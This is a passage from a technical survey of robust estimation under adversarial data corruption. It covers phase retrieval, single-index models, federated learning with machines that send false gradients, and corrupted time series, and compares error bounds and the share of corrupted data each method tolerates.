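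Their lemma gives 4‖θ*‖² as the smallest curvature in this ball, but direct differentiation gives 2‖θ*‖² at θ* and a minimum of about 1.4‖θ*‖² over the ball. This difference changes the constants but not the conclusion.

The final error is of order σ√ε/‖θ*‖, plus a sampling error that goes to zero as the batches grow. The first term shrinks as ‖θ*‖ grows because the labels then respond more strongly to changes in θ. Each step needs a fresh batch of about d log d rows.

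To find a starting point, Buna and Rebeschini use the vectors yx, whose covariance matrix is

(3‖θ*‖⁴ + σ²)I + 12‖θ*‖²θ*θ*ᵀ.

The variance is 15‖θ*‖⁴ + σ² along θ* and 3‖θ*‖⁴ + σ² in every perpendicular direction, so the top eigenvector gives the direction of θ*. If the noise has mean zero, the mean label is ‖θ*‖², which gives the length of θ*.

The difficulty is to compute this eigenvector from corrupted rows. Buna and Rebeschini offer two options, and neither is fully satisfactory:

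- **Estimate a related matrix column by column.** The mean of yxxᵀ has the same top eigenvector. A robust mean for each column runs quickly, but d column errors of order √ε can add up to √(dε). The method therefore tolerates only a corrupted share of order 1/d, and it needs about d² log d rows.
- **Estimate the whole covariance matrix at once.** This takes a number of rows proportional to d and tolerates a constant corrupted share, provided the noise has a bounded fourth moment. However, the known estimators take exponential time.

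*Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (Das and Batra, 2026) removes this obstacle by estimating only the top eigenvector. The algorithm sets every vector yx longer than a cut-off of order √d to zero, then applies an existing robust method for principal component analysis, which looks for directions of large variance. A cut-off that is too low distorts the eigenvector, while one that is too high leaves clean vectors long enough to make the filter unreliable. With the chosen cut-off, about d/ε rows are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

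The user must supply an upper bound b on the size of the noise (the fourth root of its fourth moment) relative to ‖θ*‖². The tolerated share of poisoned data is a constant divided by (b² + 1)², so it does not depend on the dimension d but falls quickly as b grows. Raising b from 1 to 3 reduces it by a factor of 25.

If the noise has an unknown nonzero mean, we can no longer estimate ‖θ*‖ from the average label. Buna and Rebeschini cancel the mean by pairing the rows and subtracting one label in each pair from the other. Half the difference of two clean labels equals ⟨b₁, θ*⟩⟨b₂, θ*⟩ plus mean-zero noise, where b₁ and b₂ are the sum and difference of the two feature vectors, each divided by √2. But one corrupted row corrupts its whole pair, so the corrupted share can double.

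### One hidden direction and a known curve

Phase retrieval is a special case of a single-index model, y = f(⟨x, θ*⟩) + w. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* covers a broad class of known functions f, including GELU and Swish, two common neural network activation functions that dip slightly below zero before rising. The analysis assumes standard Gaussian features, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and noise with a bounded fourth moment, and it allows strong contamination.

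It imposes two conditions on f. Let z be a standard Gaussian variable:

- **A basin around θ\*.** The curvature of the expected loss at θ* is E[z²f′(z)²] along θ* and E[f′(z)²] in every perpendicular direction. Both must be positive, and the curvature must not change too fast nearby. This ensures that the loss is strongly convex within some radius R, which does not depend on d.
- **A visible direction.** The average of f′(z)² + f(z)f″(z) must be positive. The vectors yx then have their largest variance along θ*, as in phase retrieval.

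The algorithm robustly estimates the top eigenvector of these vectors' covariance and then runs robust gradient descent. The first stage has an error of order ε^(1/4) because it finds a direction whose variance may fall short of the maximum by a fraction of order √ε. Tilting a unit vector away from θ* by a small angle φ lowers the variance by only about φ², so the direction can be off by an angle of order ε^(1/4). Gradient descent then reduces the error to order σ√ε.

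The tolerated share does not depend on d, but it can be very small because the starting error must be below R. For phase retrieval, the general condition guarantees a radius of only about 0.03, while Buna and Rebeschini obtain 0.11. With all other constants set to 1, ε^(1/4) is below 0.03 only if ε is below about one in a million. The true basin is larger than the guaranteed one, so the method may tolerate more in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

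| Result | Model | Tolerated share ε | Rows | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buna and Rebeschini, fast start | Phase retrieval | 1/d | d² | σ√ε/‖θ*‖ |
| Das and Batra | Phase retrieval | Constant, smaller for noisier labels | d/ε | σ√ε/‖θ*‖ |
| *Convex Basins* | Single-index, ‖θ*‖ = 1 | Constant that depends on f and the noise | d/ε^(3/2) | σ√ε |

The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and sampling error. All three results require standard Gaussian features.

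A neural network layer combines many such units with unknown directions. *Convex Basins* leaves open the case of models with several directions and suggests that they would need robust estimates of much higher moments.

If the adversary can change only labels, f need not be known. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for Gaussian features and almost any f that never decreases, even one with jumps. Its squared loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The algorithm follows a direction field built from the properties of Gaussian features and monotone functions, rather than the gradient.

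### Machines that send false gradients

In federated learning, the training rows stay on many machines, such as users' phones. A server sends out the current θ, each machine returns the average gradient of its own rows, and the server combines the returned vectors into one step. A faulty or hijacked machine can return any vector.

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Machine Learning in High Dimensions*, let an adversary control up to q of the m machines. The adversary sees all the data and may choose different machines in every round. The server is given q and filters the m reported gradients. If the expected loss is strongly convex and q is at most a constant fraction of m, the parameter error falls to order √(q/N) + √(d/N) after about log N rounds, where N is the total number of rows.

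The first term, √(q/N), is the usual √ε error applied to machines. A fraction q/m of the machines is corrupted, and each honest machine averages over its N/m rows, which reduces the spread of the honest reports to about √(m/N). Multiplying √(q/m) by √(m/N) gives √(q/N). Suppose 1,000 machines hold 100 rows each, the adversary controls 50 of them, and d = 100. With constants set to 1, the bound is 0.022 + 0.032 = 0.054. An earlier method that took a geometric median of the gradients had an error of order √(dq/N), or 0.22 here.

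This adversary is more flexible than one who poisons rows. A poisoned row stays the same throughout training, so its features and label determine its gradient at each θ. A hijacked machine can send a new false gradient in every round, and these gradients need not all be consistent with any one dataset. A method that protects against q such machines therefore also protects against poisoned rows confined to q machines.

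An attacker can also spread poisoned rows across machines. In the example, one extreme row on each machine makes up only 1% of the rows but can corrupt every report. The server cannot remove those rows because it sees only averages. Each machine therefore needs protection against poisoned rows even when the server is protected against false gradients.

### Corrupted time series

Every result so far assumes that the clean rows are independent. In a time series, each observation depends on the previous ones. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study a linear dynamical system, in which a vector x_t of d coordinates evolves as

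x_{t+1} = A*x_t + w_{t+1}.

The goal is to estimate the d × d matrix A* from a single series of length T. The noise vectors w_t are independent standard Gaussians. The system must be strictly stable, meaning that the effect of a shock dies out. More precisely, the norms of all the powers of A*, starting with the identity, must have a finite sum J. If d = 1 and A* = 0.9, then J = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

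The adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the observations arbitrarily, but must choose which times to corrupt without seeing the data. This is weaker than strong contamination because the adversary cannot target the most informative times. Each corrupted observation still affects two steps, as the outcome of one and the starting point of the next.

The estimator first discards every step in which either observation has an unusually large coordinate. It then fits A* by least squares, with a separate correction vector for each remaining step and a penalty on the total length of these vectors. For a fixed A, the best correction is zero unless the residual is long, so the method is a form of Huber regression on filtered features. It is similar to the method of Pensia, Jog and Loh but uses a much simpler filter. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi explain that more sophisticated filters are hard to analyse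 here because the usual concentration arguments don't apply to dependent observations.

The theorem assumes that A* has at most k nonzero entries. The user must also know the sum of their absolute values, which limits the search. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the estimate is of order

√(k/T) + √(dε),

measured by the square root of the sum of squared errors in the entries. The bound contains a factor √d that the robust gradient methods avoid. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi say that it is probably close to the best possible for estimating A* and the corruptions together, but not for estimating A* alone.

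The theorem's conditions are also demanding. As stated, they require T to exceed J⁴k² times the number of corrupted observations, up to constants and logarithms, so ε must be below about 1/(J⁴k²). The experiments use d = 50, k = 150 and matrices whose largest eigenvalue has absolute value 0.9, which makes J at least 10. The limit on ε is then at most about 4 in a billion, but the experiments corrupt up to 10% of at most 800 observations.

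The main test added large heavy-tailed outliers at random times to 20 simulated series for each of 20 matrices. It compared the penalised estimator with ordinary least squares and five other robust methods. The error fell as the series grew longer for all but one of the robust methods, but not for least squares. At 10% corruption, the best method was a relaxation of trimmed least squares that jointly selects which observations and which steps between them to rely on. This method has no proven error bound, because the theorem covers only the penalised estimator.

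If the data consist of many independent series instead of one, each series can be treated as a row. Kanakeri and Mitra (2025) use this to handle strong contamination of an ε fraction of the series, but their method does not apply to a single series.
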